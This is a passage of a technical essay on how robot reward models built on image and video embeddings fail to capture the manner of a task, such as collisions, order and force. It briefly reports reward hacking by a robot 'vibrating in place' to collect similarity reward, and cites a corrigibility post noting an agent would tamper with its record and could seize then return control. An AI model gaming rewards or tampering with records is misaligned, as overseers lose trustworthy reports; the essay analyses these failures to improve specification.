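# Specifying how a robot carries out a task, not only the result

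## Why a picture of the finished task leaves out how it was done

In robot learning, a machine acquires a skill from data or from trial and error instead of repeating motions that an engineer programmed, but someone still has to specify the skill. Engineers used to write a separate formula for every task, such as the distance between a block and its target. Many now supply a sentence, a demonstration or a photograph of the finished scene, and have a general-purpose neural network judge how well the robot's behaviour fits it. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use such networks to judge robots.

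A photograph specifies a result well. For example, a picture of a plate in a rack clearly shows where the plate should end up. But people also care how the robot gets the plate there, including whether it bumps a cup on the way. A manner requirement constrains what happens during the task, and nobody can verify from the final situation alone whether it was met.

### Policies, rewards and executions

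A policy is the rule, today usually a neural network, that turns what the robot currently observes into its next action. The world is in some state $s_t$ at each time step $t$, the policy picks an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state. A reward function $R$ attaches a number to each such step. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the expected total, called the return, goes up:

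$$g(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $\tau$ is the execution, or trajectory, recorded as a sequence of states or video frames from the start of the task to its end. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The end state is what the final image shows of the situation when the execution stops.

A designer can reward how the robot carries out a task, because the sum runs over the whole execution. For example, a designer who can compute whether the gripper is touching the cup at each step can subtract points when it is. But if the designer replaces $R$ with a comparison to a picture of the finished task, the picture doesn't show how the robot did it.

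### Scoring an image against a goal

That comparison needs an encoder, a trained network that turns an image, a clip or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training places the embeddings of similar content close together. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

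CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text, trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used it as a reward function with no further training. Let $u$ be the embedding of the task sentence and $v_s$ the embedding of a camera image of the state $s$. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two:

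$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s) = \cos(u, v_s) = \frac{u \cdot v_s}{\|u\| \, \|v_s\|}$$

Dividing by the lengths $\|u\|$ and $\|v_s\|$ leaves only the angle between the embeddings. If the goal is given as an image instead of a sentence, $u$ is the embedding of that image.

Using single-sentence descriptions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", this reward trained a simulated humanoid to perform five of eight tasks with a 100% success rate, including kneeling, the lotus position and the splits. The success rate was 64% for putting hands on hips and 0% for both standing on one leg and crossing the arms. Nearly all of these tasks are poses, which one frame can show, and a run counted as a success if the robot performed the task for at least half of the time steps. The result is therefore good evidence that an image score can specify a posture, but it gives no evidence about how the robot moved into it.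 The method is also dated, since Liang and colleagues list it among the early reward models, and recent ones train on large robot datasets that include failures.

Goal images have meanwhile found a second use, in planning. A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from a robot's actions, often directly in embedding space. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, describe the usual procedure. The encoder turns the goal image into an embedding $z_g$. For each candidate sequence of actions the world model predicts the embedding $\hat{z}_T$ that the robot would end at, and the cost of the candidate is the squared distance

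$$\|\hat{z}_T - z_g\|^2$$

A search method samples many candidate plans, keeps those whose predicted ends are closest to the encoded goal, samples again around them, and returns the best it has found. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes the same way of scoring plans, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, call the approach a common way to turn a pretrained world model into a controller. As Hara and Suzuki point out, only this distance is used to rank the candidates. A plan that sweeps through a row of glasses gets the same score as a plan that goes around them if their predicted ends are the same.

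Embeddings can describe even the finished state poorly. On a cube-stacking task, Hara and Suzuki tried to recover the position of the robot's hand from the embedding and found a median error of 3.2 cm, where the task allowed 2 cm. Extra training on the hand position cut the error to 0.14 cm, but even a perfect description of the result would leave out how the robot carried out the task.

### Two robots and a lid

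In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) gave a two-armed robot the kind of instruction people give each other, which was to lift a lid with both hands and put it on the table carefully, "without colliding with the bowl". In their video the lid hits the bowl, but the reward models they tested (learned models that score an execution against a task description) did not lower their scores for the collision.

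Now take two robots with this instruction. Robot A carries the lid around the bowl and sets it down. Robot B takes the direct route and knocks the bowl, which tips, rocks and settles back where it stood. Both lids end in the same place. If the last frames $o_T^A$ and $o_T^B$ match, then for every function $f$ and every goal $g$

$$f(o_T^A, g) = f(o_T^B, g)$$

and the two robots get the same score. A better encoder or a sharper camera makes no difference, because the inputs are equal. A sentence fares no better than a goal image here: the words "without colliding" do enter the text embedding, but the last frame holds no evidence for or against them. Two real photographs never agree to the pixel, of course, so real scores would differ slightly. The difference would come from a shadow or a bowl that stands two millimetres to the left, and could favour either robot.

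Bowls rarely settle back so neatly, and many careless executions leave visible damage. A robot that left the bowl on its side would fail to match a goal image that shows it upright. This matters when interpreting evidence on how often robots finish a task badly. In *SafeStage*, a set of 97 simulated tasks, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask a robot to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is standing on the can. A robot that grabs the can drops the bottle but still passes the standard success check, which examines only the can. A photograph of the whole table would show the fallen bottle. The check misses the failure because it covers too little of the end state, which is a smaller problem than the one with the lid.

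Luo and colleagues tested four robot policies with ordinary instructions and found that 33.7% of executions reached the goal but only 9.8% reached it safely, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe. In the 40 tasks about conduct during execution (transport routes, contacts, protected regions), about half of the successes were unsafe. These results show that current policies often succeed unsafely when a task allows it. They are not accident rates for ordinary housework, because every task in the set deliberately includes an unsafe way to succeed.

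### Adding up the frames

The obvious remedy is to look at the frames in between. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model whether a robot collided with anything "at any point during the trajectory" and tells it to check the middle frames for brief contacts. With a goal image, the easiest way to include the middle frames is to compute every frame's similarity to the goal and add up the results.

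This makes matters worse for the lid. The numbers below are invented, but their pattern is what one should expect:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A, around the bowl | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 4.10 |
| Robot B, through the bowl | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Robot B hits the bowl in frame 3. A tilted bowl looks slightly different from the goal image, so suppose the collision lowers Robot B's reward by 0.10 in that frame. The direct route more than makes up for this, because the lid arrives two frames sooner and then receives the full reward in each frame it stays in place. Robot B's reward matches or exceeds Robot A's in every frame, so no discount factor reverses the order. The sum measures how early the scene resembles the goal, and for how long. A collision affects it only by briefly changing how the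 scene looks, and Robot A's arm could cause the same change by moving harmlessly in front of the bowl.

*Dejavu* (2025) describes how a robot trained on similarity can find a pose that looks right and then keep "vibrating in place", collecting reward without finishing the task. It addresses this by adding a term for motion and a penalty for idling. *MVR* (2026) reports that scores from single images favour particular static poses and work poorly when the desired behaviour is itself a movement.

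Careful routes suffer in particular, because they often begin by moving away from the goal. Liu and colleagues prove the point with a small example. A point travels along the curve $(s, s^2)$ towards a goal at $s = 2$, and its squared distance to the goal is

$$D(s) = (s-2)^2 + (s^2-4)^2$$

This distance is 18 at $s = -1$ and 20 at $s = 0$, which is further along the only route. For a planner that can look ahead by at most 0.625, every step forward increases the distance, so it never moves, even though its predictions are exact and its search is perfect. The effect also appears in simulated robot tasks. When Liu and colleagues aimed the planner at nearby waypoints instead of the final goal image, average success over four tasks rose from 9.2% to 59.8%. On one of them, pushing a T-shaped block, all 89 successful executions took a detour, while 100 of the 125 failures under the final-goal score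 had stalled. They were concerned with getting the task done at all, but a score that penalises detours also favours Robot B's path over Robot A's, which detours around the bowl. Liang and colleagues note a related case in which a robot draws back to improve its grip, and measuring progress by distance to the goal counts this useful move as lost progress.

Could one pay for improvement instead, rewarding each frame by how much closer it is to the goal than the frame before? Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel:

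$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\text{sim}_t - \text{sim}_{t-1}\big) = \text{sim}_T - \text{sim}_0$$

Both robots start from the same scene, so only the last frame is left to tell them apart, and it cannot.

### Four kinds of manner requirement

The lid and the bowl illustrate one kind of requirement that the last frame doesn't show. Others are missing from it for different reasons and need different remedies.

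Forbidden states are situations that must not occur at any moment of the execution, such as contact between lid and bowl. In *SafeStage*, a robot has to carry a dumbbell with enough clearance from a pair of glasses, and coming too close is a violation even if nothing breaks. A single violation means the execution has failed, however well the robot does the rest.

Some requirements depend on what happened earlier. Some of these concern order, such as taking the bottle off the coffee can before moving the can. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of serving food, which deserves a reward only if the server washed their hands beforehand and has done nothing since to dirty them. Images of the serving alone can't show whether the server did this. Other requirements concern how often something happens. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*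 (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011), a care robot has to make sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours.

A robot can do the same task at different speeds and with different amounts of force. *Task Success is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should pick up bread gently enough not to squash it. Setting the lid down rather than dropping it from a small height is another example. A single frame, even one taken partway through the task, doesn't show speed, and force may leave no visible mark in any frame.

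A picture of the finished task also may not show side effects that nobody listed. Guan and colleagues describe a robot that forces open a cabinet door and may damage the hinge, though the damage is not immediately noticeable. They argue that nobody can write out every such consideration beforehand, because the range of household tasks is unbounded. The instruction about the lid, for example, names the bowl but does not mention hot water that drips from the lid onto someone's hand and has dried by the end.

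The kinds overlap. If the instruction had been only "put the lid on the table", the knock against the bowl would have been an unlisted side effect. Contact, order and speed are facts about the execution, but whether a harm counts as unlisted depends on what the person giving the instruction thought of.

### What the state records

Whether a requirement concerns the end state or the manner of reaching it depends on what the state includes. Thiébaux and colleagues study rewards for sequences of states, and the standard way to handle such rewards is to enlarge the state until it contains the relevant history. To reward a robot only the first time it reaches some goal, it is enough to add one bit that records whether it has reached the goal before. The same method works for the requirement that the lid never touch the bowl. Let $h_0 = 0$, and let $h$ switch permanently to 1 when the lid touches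 the bowl. The requirement then becomes $h_T = 0$, a condition on the final state. Similarly, the state can include a running maximum for the force requirement and a timer for the pill requirement. If the state held a complete log of the past, every requirement on how the task is done would become a requirement on the end state.

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, a post about AI systems that let people switch them off, Steven Byrnes separates preferences about the world after a course of action from preferences about what happens during it. A plan that takes control away from people and later hands it back would satisfy "Humans will ultimately wind up in control" but not "Humans will remain in control." Similarly, a condition on the final state alone would allow the bowl to tip and settle back. A reader objected in the comments that states contain records, so if a logbook lists every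 event, a preference about the past is just a preference about what the book contains in the end. Byrnes replied that if the agent can tamper with the book, it will. If the book is perfect and tamper-proof, he thought it more helpful to say that the agent has preferences about histories, and that the book is a detail of how its designers built those preferences in.

The reply seems right for robots, and it matters in practice. Suppose a touch sensor on the bowl switches on a lamp that stays lit in view of the camera. The final photograph then distinguishes Robot A from Robot B. But somebody had to think of the bowl, install the sensor and make sure that no robot earns a good score by blocking the lamp with the lid.

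An ordinary photograph has no such lamp. The table may well carry records of what happened, such as a scratch under the bowl or a strained hinge, but the image shows only those that face the camera. Thiébaux and colleagues warn that constructing a state enlarged with memory can be very difficult, and that its size slows down many solution methods. A designer who adds memory by hand also cannot reserve a bit for a side effect they have not thought of. A video of the whole execution records everything visible to the camera, whether or not anyone foresaw that it would matter, but a score computed from the video can use only what the encoder preserves.

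## How a video clip becomes a single goal score

A video-level goal is a demonstration clip or a description that a program compares with a whole video of the execution. The program picks some frames from the video, encodes them, pools the results into one embedding, compares it with the goal's embedding, and gives the robot the resulting number as reward. Information about a knock against the bowl can be lost at several of these steps, and the remedy depends on which step loses it.

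### The simplest version

Suppose the program keeps $n$ evenly spaced frames of an execution. An image encoder such as CLIP turns them into embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, each scaled to length 1. The program averages these and compares the average with the goal embedding $z_g$:

$$\bar e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i, \qquad \text{score} = \cos(\bar e, z_g)$$

The goal embedding comes from a sentence, or from a demonstration clip processed in the same way. *Intrinsic Temporal Adaptation of CLIP for Partially Relevant Video Retrieval* (2026) says that the standard approach in video search with CLIP is to encode each frame separately and handle anything to do with time afterwards. Averaging the frame embeddings ignores their order, so a clip of a robot putting a lid on a pot gets the same score when it is played backwards and shows the robot taking the lid off.

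Video search programs often skip the average and keep only the frame that best matches the query. This makes sense for finding a video that contains a certain moment, but it would be a poor way to judge a robot, because bad frames could never lower the score. *Wan-R1* (2026) scores generated videos of robot behaviour against a reference recording. It stretches the two to a common length, averages the cosines of corresponding frames, and adds separate terms for temporal order and the endpoint.

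Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, use a video generator to produce the goal clip from a task description. They sample 16 frames from the goal clip and 16 from the robot's video, encode each set, and flatten each encoding into one long list of numbers. The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists. This compares each part of the robot's video with the corresponding part of the goal clip, so the score reflects timing, but a robot that does everything right at a different pace can score lower. Wang and colleagues say that the video-level goal alone is not enough to train a good policy, and they combine it with a goal image and the simulator's task reward.

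### One payment at the end of the episode

Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, built an early robot reward on an encoder that processes the clip as a whole. The encoder, S3D, had learned from short videos of people doing everyday activities, paired with text. RoboCLIP stores the 128 camera images of an episode, reduces them to 32 and encodes these as $z^v$. The demonstration clip or task sentence becomes $z^d$, and the reward at time $t$ in an episode that ends at $T$ is

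$$r(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t \neq T \\ z^d \cdot z^v & t = T \end{cases}$$

The dot product here is the cosine without the division by the two lengths. Because RoboCLIP gives a reward only once, a robot can't collect extra reward by arriving early and standing still, as Robot B did under the frame-by-frame sum. But the learning algorithm gets only one number for 128 actions, so if a knock lowers that number, the algorithm needs many episodes to identify which action caused the knock.

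The score does preserve some of the manner in which a task is done. Sontakke and colleagues report that policies copied the style of their single demonstration. In one simulated kitchen task, the demonstrator opened a sliding cabinet with a wide circular sweep, and the learned policy swept in the same way, missed on the first try and readjusted. In another, the demonstrator twirled the robot's wrist. The policy twirled too, missed the point of contact with the handle, and opened the hinged cabinet by pushing near the hinge. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from watching videos of two tasks. The movements were also large and filled much of the clip, so they should be far easier to preserve than a brief knock.

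When Sontakke and colleagues replaced the video encoder with CLIP and gave it only the last frame, the robot learned almost nothing useful. Adding more demonstrations also made the results worse. Because the dot product is linear, comparing a video with several demonstrations is the same as comparing it with the average of their embeddings, which may not be the embedding of any successful execution. A designer therefore can't expect to specify "go around the bowl on either side" by combining one clip of each route.

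### Events that fall between the frames

In a 10-second clip, eight evenly spaced frames are 1.25 seconds apart. If the bowl rocks for half a second, the chance that one of the frames captures it is about $0.5/1.25 = 0.4$. The other 60% of the time, if the bowl settles where it stood, the frames show no sign that it moved.

In general, $n$ frames spread over a clip of length $L$ miss an event of duration $d$ with a probability of about

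$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{nd}{L}\right)$$

Twenty frames always catch the half-second rocking, but the contact itself may be much shorter. If it lasts a twentieth of a second, even 32 frames miss it 84% of the time, and the program then has to rely on the bowl moving visibly afterwards. RoboCLIP reduces 128 images to 32. If the spacing is even, it keeps every fourth image, so an event visible in only one image is lost three times out of four.

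### Events that the average dilutes

More frames solve the sampling problem but not the next one. Suppose a program averages 32 frames. In a clean clip every frame has the same embedding $u$. In the other clip, 30 frames have this embedding and two frames show the tilted bowl, with an embedding $b$ whose cosine with $u$ is 0.8. The cosine between the two averaged clips is

$$\frac{30 + 2 \cdot 0.8}{\sqrt{30^2 + 2^2 + 2 \cdot 30 \cdot 2 \cdot 0.8}} = \frac{31.6}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.9993$$

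The two bad frames lower the score by only 0.0007, because they turn the averaged embedding by about two degrees and the cosine hardly changes at small angles. Averaging the 32 separate cosines, as in the frame-by-frame part of *Wan-R1*, would give 0.9875, a drop about 17 times as large. Scoring the clip by its worst frame would give 0.8.

Harmless differences can easily lower the score more than the knock does. If the light or the camera position has changed slightly since the demonstration, a perfectly careful execution might have a cosine of 0.99 with the demonstration, which is a drop 14 times as large as the one from the knock. Once the match is imperfect, the two bad frames could even raise the score if a tilted bowl happens to look more like something in the demonstration.

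The table combines both effects for the half-second event in a 10-second clip, again with a cosine of 0.8 between bad and ordinary frames.

| Frames | Chance that all frames miss the event | Cosine with a clean clip if the frames catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 60% | 0.9971 (one bad frame) |
| 12 | about 40% | 0.9987 (one bad frame) |
| 16 | about 20% | 0.9993 (one bad frame) |
| 32 | 0% | 0.9993 (two bad frames) |

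The event fills 5% of the clip, so on average it fills 5% of the frames, regardless of how many are sampled. Adding frames mostly just removes the large chance of missing the event, which will still barely affect the score. Using shorter clips helps more. In a two-second segment with eight frames, the same event takes up two of the eight, and the cosine falls to 0.988. But averaging the scores of all five segments loses most of this gain.

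### Encoders that mix the frames

This arithmetic holds for plain averaging, but encoders such as S3D combine information from different frames before they produce a single embedding, so two unusual frames can in principle change the result by any amount. ViCLIP, a video counterpart of CLIP, also combines information across frames. It takes eight evenly spaced frames and computes its representation of each image region using attention over regions from all eight. It can therefore represent movement, such as a leg that is behind the body in one frame and in front of it in the next, but not an event that occurs only between the sampled frames.

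*LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina et al., 2026) compared averaged CLIP frames with ViCLIP, a model that mixes information across frames and was trained for the paper on millions of captioned clips. On Kinetics-400, a test of recognising human actions, averaging scored 61.2% and ViCLIP 63.3%. The gap was wider on another action test, HMDB51 (48.1% against 61.4%), and on a combined measure over five benchmarks (53.2 against 62.0). Some of this gain may come from the extra training rather than from mixing frames. The Kinetics result is more relevant here because it shows that a few frames in no particular order are usually enough to name an action. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that an encoder captures how somebody performed the action.

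In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that averaging across frames, which earlier work had found sufficient for video search, is not enough for judging a robot's progress, since a reversed video should usually get a very different reward. Their reward model encodes 12 frames separately, then passes them in order, together with the task sentence, to a second network that outputs the score. They found that when video and text were embedded separately and compared by cosine similarity, the video embedding lost too much of what mattered for the task. In a test where the robot reached for different objects in the same scene and only one was correct, the cosine version picked the right video 60% of the time and the joint version 80%. The test measured only which object the robot grasped, so gentle and rough grasps of the right object would both have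 counted as correct.

### What captions teach an encoder to ignore

Even an encoder that receives the right frames and mixes them well may produce the same score for Robot A and Robot B, because of how it was trained. CLIP, ViCLIP and Video-Language Critic all learn from pairs of a visual input and a text. For $N$ clips $v^i$ with captions $c^i$ and a score $S$, one half of the training loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp S(v^i, c^i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp S(v^i, c^j)}$$

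and the other half exchanges the roles of clips and captions. The loss falls when a clip scores higher with its own caption than with the captions of other clips. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best possible score depends on a clip only through how likely each caption is to accompany it. If an annotator would write "a robot lifts a lid" for the careful and the careless execution alike, the ideal score makes no difference between them. More data of the same kind would only bring the network closer to this ideal.

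Most actual captions are of this kind. Hochlehnert and colleagues instructed a small model to write theirs in 20 words or less, and they acknowledge that this limits how rich the captions can be. The network often doesn't need the action, because, as Alakuijala and colleagues note, it can solve part of the matching task by connecting objects named in the caption to objects in the scene.

The argument is weaker when the goal is a demonstration clip, because two videos that differ only in ways no caption mentions can still have different embeddings. This may be why the embedding captured the twirling wrist in RoboCLIP. But training on captions does not ensure that embeddings reflect such differences. *TraVEL* (2026), a method for searching driving videos, addresses this by also training on the vehicle's measured motion, so that clips with similar motion get similar embeddings. It keeps a separate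 objective for matching clips to text. A robot's recorded contact forces could serve the same purpose if somebody collected them along with the videos.

### Teaching a score to rise

RoboCLIP's reward arrives only at the end. To get a useful reward at every step, Alakuijala and colleagues added a ranking term to the caption loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}}$. Let $S(v_{1:t}, c)$ be the score after the first $t$ frames of a successful video. The full loss is

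$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \max\big(0,\; S(v^i_{1:t}, c^i) - S(v^i_{1:t+1}, c^i)\big)$$

The second part is positive whenever the score drops from one frame to the next, so training pushes the model towards scores that never fall during a successful attempt. With a suitable weight $\alpha$, this raised accuracy on the object test from 80% to 88%. When simulated robot arms were then trained on 25 tasks, adding the learned score to a reward for completing the task raised average success from 58% to 78%. On six tasks absent from the reward model's training, average success rose from 41% to 72%.

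This objective discourages the model from scoring how carefully the robot works. A training video in which the robot knocks the bowl and then finishes the job counts as a success, and the loss penalises the model if its score dips at the knock. The failure videos don't correct this, because Alakuijala and colleagues made them by replacing the demonstrator's actions with random ones 70% of the time. The model therefore learns to tell competent behaviour from flailing, but not careful behaviour from careless. They intended to separate what a robot should accomplish from how, and they count it as an advantage that a policy can finish faster than its demonstrators did. *Robometer* (2026), a newer reward model, likewise estimates progress after every frame.

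### MVR: rewarding a gait

*MVR* best illustrates what a clip score can add, using the example of running. Under a single-frame score, the robot does best by holding whichever pose most resembles "a humanoid robot running". A clip shows the legs alternating, and an encoder that mixes frames can score this alternation above a frozen stride. In the experiments, a simulated humanoid trained on the task reward plus an image score reached a return of 15 out of a possible 1000 on running. It reached 648 with the task reward alone and 749 with MVR.

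MVR renders one episode in nine as a video, from one of four viewpoints around the robot, chosen at random. It cuts the video into segments of 64 steps, and ViCLIP scores each segment against the task sentence. ViCLIP usually takes eight frames per segment, so it receives only every eighth step. Rendering every step would be too slow for training runs of ten million steps, so MVR learns a function $f(s)$ that estimates a state's relevance from the robot's measurements, such as joint angles.

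It learns this function from paired comparisons. Take two segments with ViCLIP scores $\psi$ and $\psi'$, and let $\bar f$ and $\bar f'$ be the averages of $f$ over their states. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the probability that the first segment fits the task better is

$$P_{\text{video}} = \sigma(\psi - \psi'), \qquad P_{\text{state}} = \sigma(\bar f - \bar f')$$

according to the videos and the states respectively, and training adjusts $f$ until the two agree. A second loss term reduces the effect of the viewpoint by making the state representations of two segments as similar to each other as their video embeddings are.

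The score is again an average over time, so two segments that contain the same states in a different order have the same $\bar f$, even if ViCLIP rated them differently. The robot receives only an estimate of which states tend to occur in good gaits, and it could still score well on $f$ alone by staying in the single best state. The task reward prevents this by requiring a running speed of 5 m/s. Without the task reward, the method failed on all four tasks that *MVR* tested this way, including standing, with returns that stayed below 10.

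The two rewards are combined as

$$r(s) = r_{\text{task}}(s) + w\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\log \sigma\big(f(s) - f(s')\big)\big]$$

where $s'$ comes from the ten segments with the highest ViCLIP scores so far and $w$ is between 0.01 and 0.5. The added term is always negative, and it shrinks as the robot's states become as relevant as those in the reference segments. *MVR* describes it as approaching zero, though at equality the formula gives $\log \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$, so it would level off instead. On a task of sitting down on a movable chair, its average size towards the end of successful episodes fell to about 23% of its value early in training.

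Fading makes sense for guidance that helps a robot learn a movement, but not for a constraint, which is a limit that must hold whatever the task reward is. Avoiding the bowl should matter just as much once the robot is good at the task. The reference segments would not help either if ViCLIP scores careless executions as highly as careful ones, because the ten segments would then include both.

MVR's results across 19 tasks are good but uneven. It had the highest return on five of nine humanoid tasks, including walking (927, against 511 for the task reward alone), but on stairs it scored below the task reward alone (209 against 283). On ten tasks with a robot arm, its average success rate was 54%, compared with 44% for the task reward alone and about 51% for RoboCLIP's single reward. With only five training runs per task, the three-point difference between MVR and RoboCLIP is weak evidence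 that MVR is better.

Clip scores do not always beat image scores. *RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) tested both without any task reward, on 25 prompts such as "cartwheel", "do lunges" and "headstand". GPT-4o compared the resulting behaviour with that of a policy trained on image scores. Policies trained on clip scores won only 40% or 45% of the comparisons, depending on the learning algorithm. Several of the prompts are poses, for which a clip adds little, and a language model's verdict is a rough measure. Still, I would not assume that a reward captures movement just because its encoder accepts video. The paper's own method, which won 83%, generates a video from the prompt, finds similar states in the robot's past experience, and imitates how often each of these states occurs, which again mostly ignores their order.

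Going from one camera viewpoint to four raised MVR's returns by almost 100 points on running, on walking over slopes and on the movable-chair task. But each video still shows only one side of the robot, so a violation visible from only one of the four viewpoints would appear in about a quarter of the videos. Encoding all four views together could address this, but it gave lower returns on all four tasks in the comparison, including 511 instead of 757 on the movable chair.

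MVR comes closest to judging manner in that same chair task. The task reward is high whenever the robot is close to the chair, including when it sits on the chair's leg, leans over or perches on the edge. MVR's added term lowers the reward for these positions. But a single frame can show all three postures, and the goal sentence is only "a humanoid robot sitting on a chair". The sentence for level ground, stairs and slopes alike is "a humanoid robot walking". Neither sentence describes how hard the robot sits down or how heavily it treads.

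## Speed, care and gentleness: what video shows and what it hides

A designer who wants a soft landing could add "gently" to MVR's goal sentence, making it "a humanoid robot sitting down gently". For the score to reward a soft landing, the video has to show how it differs from a hard one, and the encoder has to connect that difference with the word "gently". Research on adverbs has mostly tested the second condition, using videos of people.

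### Adverbs as changes to an action

An adverb looks different with every verb. Slow stirring and slow pouring have little in common on screen, so an encoder can't learn "slowly" as one fixed visual pattern. Doughty, Laptev and colleagues (2019), in *Action Modifiers*, therefore treated an adverb as something that changes the embedding of an action. Let $g(a)$ be the embedding of a verb such as "roll". Each adverb $m$ has its own matrix $W_m$, and the embedding of "roll quickly" is $W_m g(a)$. The embedding $f$ of a matching video should lie closer to this point than to $W_{\bar m} g(a)$, where $\bar m$ is the opposite adverb. With $d$ for distance, training reduces

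$$\max\big(0,\; d(f, W_m g(a)) - d(f, W_{\bar m} g(a)) + 1\big)$$

which reaches zero once the right adverb is closer by at least 1. A second loss of the same form separates the action from other actions. The matrix moves a verb by $(W_m - I)\,g(a)$, so the size and direction of the move depend on the verb. This flexibility helps: when the researchers moved every verb by the same learned amount instead, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 74.9%.

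These percentages come from a test in which the program receives a video and its verb, then chooses between the correct adverb and its antonym, so guessing would score 50%. The videos were online instructions, mostly for cooking and repairs, and the labels came from narrators' phrases, such as "quickly rolling our lemons". The paper opens with the example of folding a meringue gently, but it does not test "gently". Its six adverbs are quickly, slowly, finely, coarsely, partially and completely. A photograph of the finished dish would often be enough to identify the last four.

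*How Do You Do It?* (Doughty and Snoek, 2022) expanded the vocabulary to 34 adverbs in 17 pairs, drawn from human-written captions for existing video collections, including VATEX and MSR-VTT. Because few videos have adverb labels, a partly trained network predicted up to five adverbs for each video that had only an action label, and was then trained further on its more confident predictions. When only a fifth of the VATEX labels were used, these "pseudo-adverbs" raised accuracy from 64.2% to 67.5%. Accuracy was only 56.1% on pairings of verb and adverb that were missing from the labelled data. This figure is more relevant to robotics, because a video of a two-fingered gripper gently grasping an egg would differ from a network's training videos of people in both the verb-adverb pairing and its appearance.

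Some ordinary training methods remove information about how an action is done. One method in Doughty and Snoek's comparison trains a network to give the same answer whatever the clip's speed, which makes sense for naming actions. On VATEX it scored below plain training on average, and they attribute this to its effect on adverbs such as "quickly" and "slowly".

Moltisanti, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Action Changes by Measuring Verb-Adverb Textual Relationships*, start from the case of a robot that should grasp fragile objects gently. Instead of learning a matrix for each adverb, they computed a target from text alone. For a verb $v$, an adverb $a$ and its opposite $\bar a$, the target is

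$$\delta(v,a) = \big\| g(v\,a) - g(v\,\bar a) \big\| \cdot \cos\big(g(v), g(a)\big)$$

The first factor measures how far apart the phrases "chop finely" and "chop coarsely" are in the text embedding, and the second measures how well the adverb suits the verb. The network learns to output $\delta$ for the correct adverb, $-\delta$ for its opposite and 0 for all others. So the target for "grasp gently" reflects how people write about grasping and contains no information about force. Their new set of 7,003 cooking clips does not include "carefully" because they removed adverbs they considered too generic.

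### What the antonym scores are worth

Moltisanti and colleagues also tested a lookup table that doesn't use the video. It counts how often each adverb accompanies each verb in the training data and picks the more frequent of two opposite adverbs. On the cooking clips, it scored 85.4% in the antonym test, against 84.7% for their own method and 86.0% for the best method they compared. When the task was to rank all ten adverbs, with common adverbs counting for more, their own method had an average precision of 0.61, against 0.49 for the table and 0.38 for the method that had scored 86.0%. A high antonym score alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has recognised how somebody performed an action.

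This caution applies to the best recent results too. Bagad and Zisserman (*Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval*, 2025) started from Tarsier 2, a language model that accepts video. They prompted it to summarise a clip in one word and used its internal state at that point as the embedding. Then they trained it on 20,000 sets of three sentences, without any video. For example, training pulled "The mechanic closes the tool box" towards "The mechanic closes the box" and away from "The mechanic opens the tool box". The sets covered opposite actions, negation and edited descriptions, but had no category for adverbs. The antonym test compared the clip's embedding with those of two sentences, for example one stating that the action "is performed" slowly and the other that it is performed quickly.

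| Antonym test, accuracy in % | VATEX | MSR-VTT |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Pseudo-adverbs, trained on adverb labels | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Tarsier 2 | 57.4 | 56.6 |
| Tarsier 2 after training on sentences | 74.8 | 76.8 |
| Lookup table, no video (different split of the data) | 75.2 | 72.3 |

Training on sentences improves the score greatly, but only to about the level of the lookup table. The comparison is rough because Moltisanti and colleagues divided the videos differently. Bagad and Zisserman's model also had no access to the table's counts, but it could have a similar advantage, since the test names the verb and language models learn which adverbs go with which verbs from a great deal of text. A run with blank videos would show how much this contributes, but their comparison does not include one. Tarsier 2 without the sentence training had learned from the same text and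 scored only 57%, which is evidence against this explanation. However, its text and video embeddings matched so poorly that it may have been unable to use what it had learned.

Judging a robot's grip is harder than this test in several ways. When two robots pick up the same egg, the verb and the object are the same, so the lookup table would score 50%. The labelled videos are also easier to judge than most robot grips, because caption writers include an adverb when they find the manner worth mentioning, and most robot grips are neither strikingly gentle nor strikingly rough. Many of the adverbs don't describe how an action is done. Moltisanti and colleagues found "sit inside" and "talk outdoors" in these collections, which can be judged from a single frame. People also show effort with their whole body, by bracing or slowing down before contact, but a motorised gripper may close in the same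 way whether it stops at 5 newtons or at 50. Finally, choosing between two opposite adverbs isn't enough for a robot, which has to keep its force below the level that cracks the shell.

### Speed

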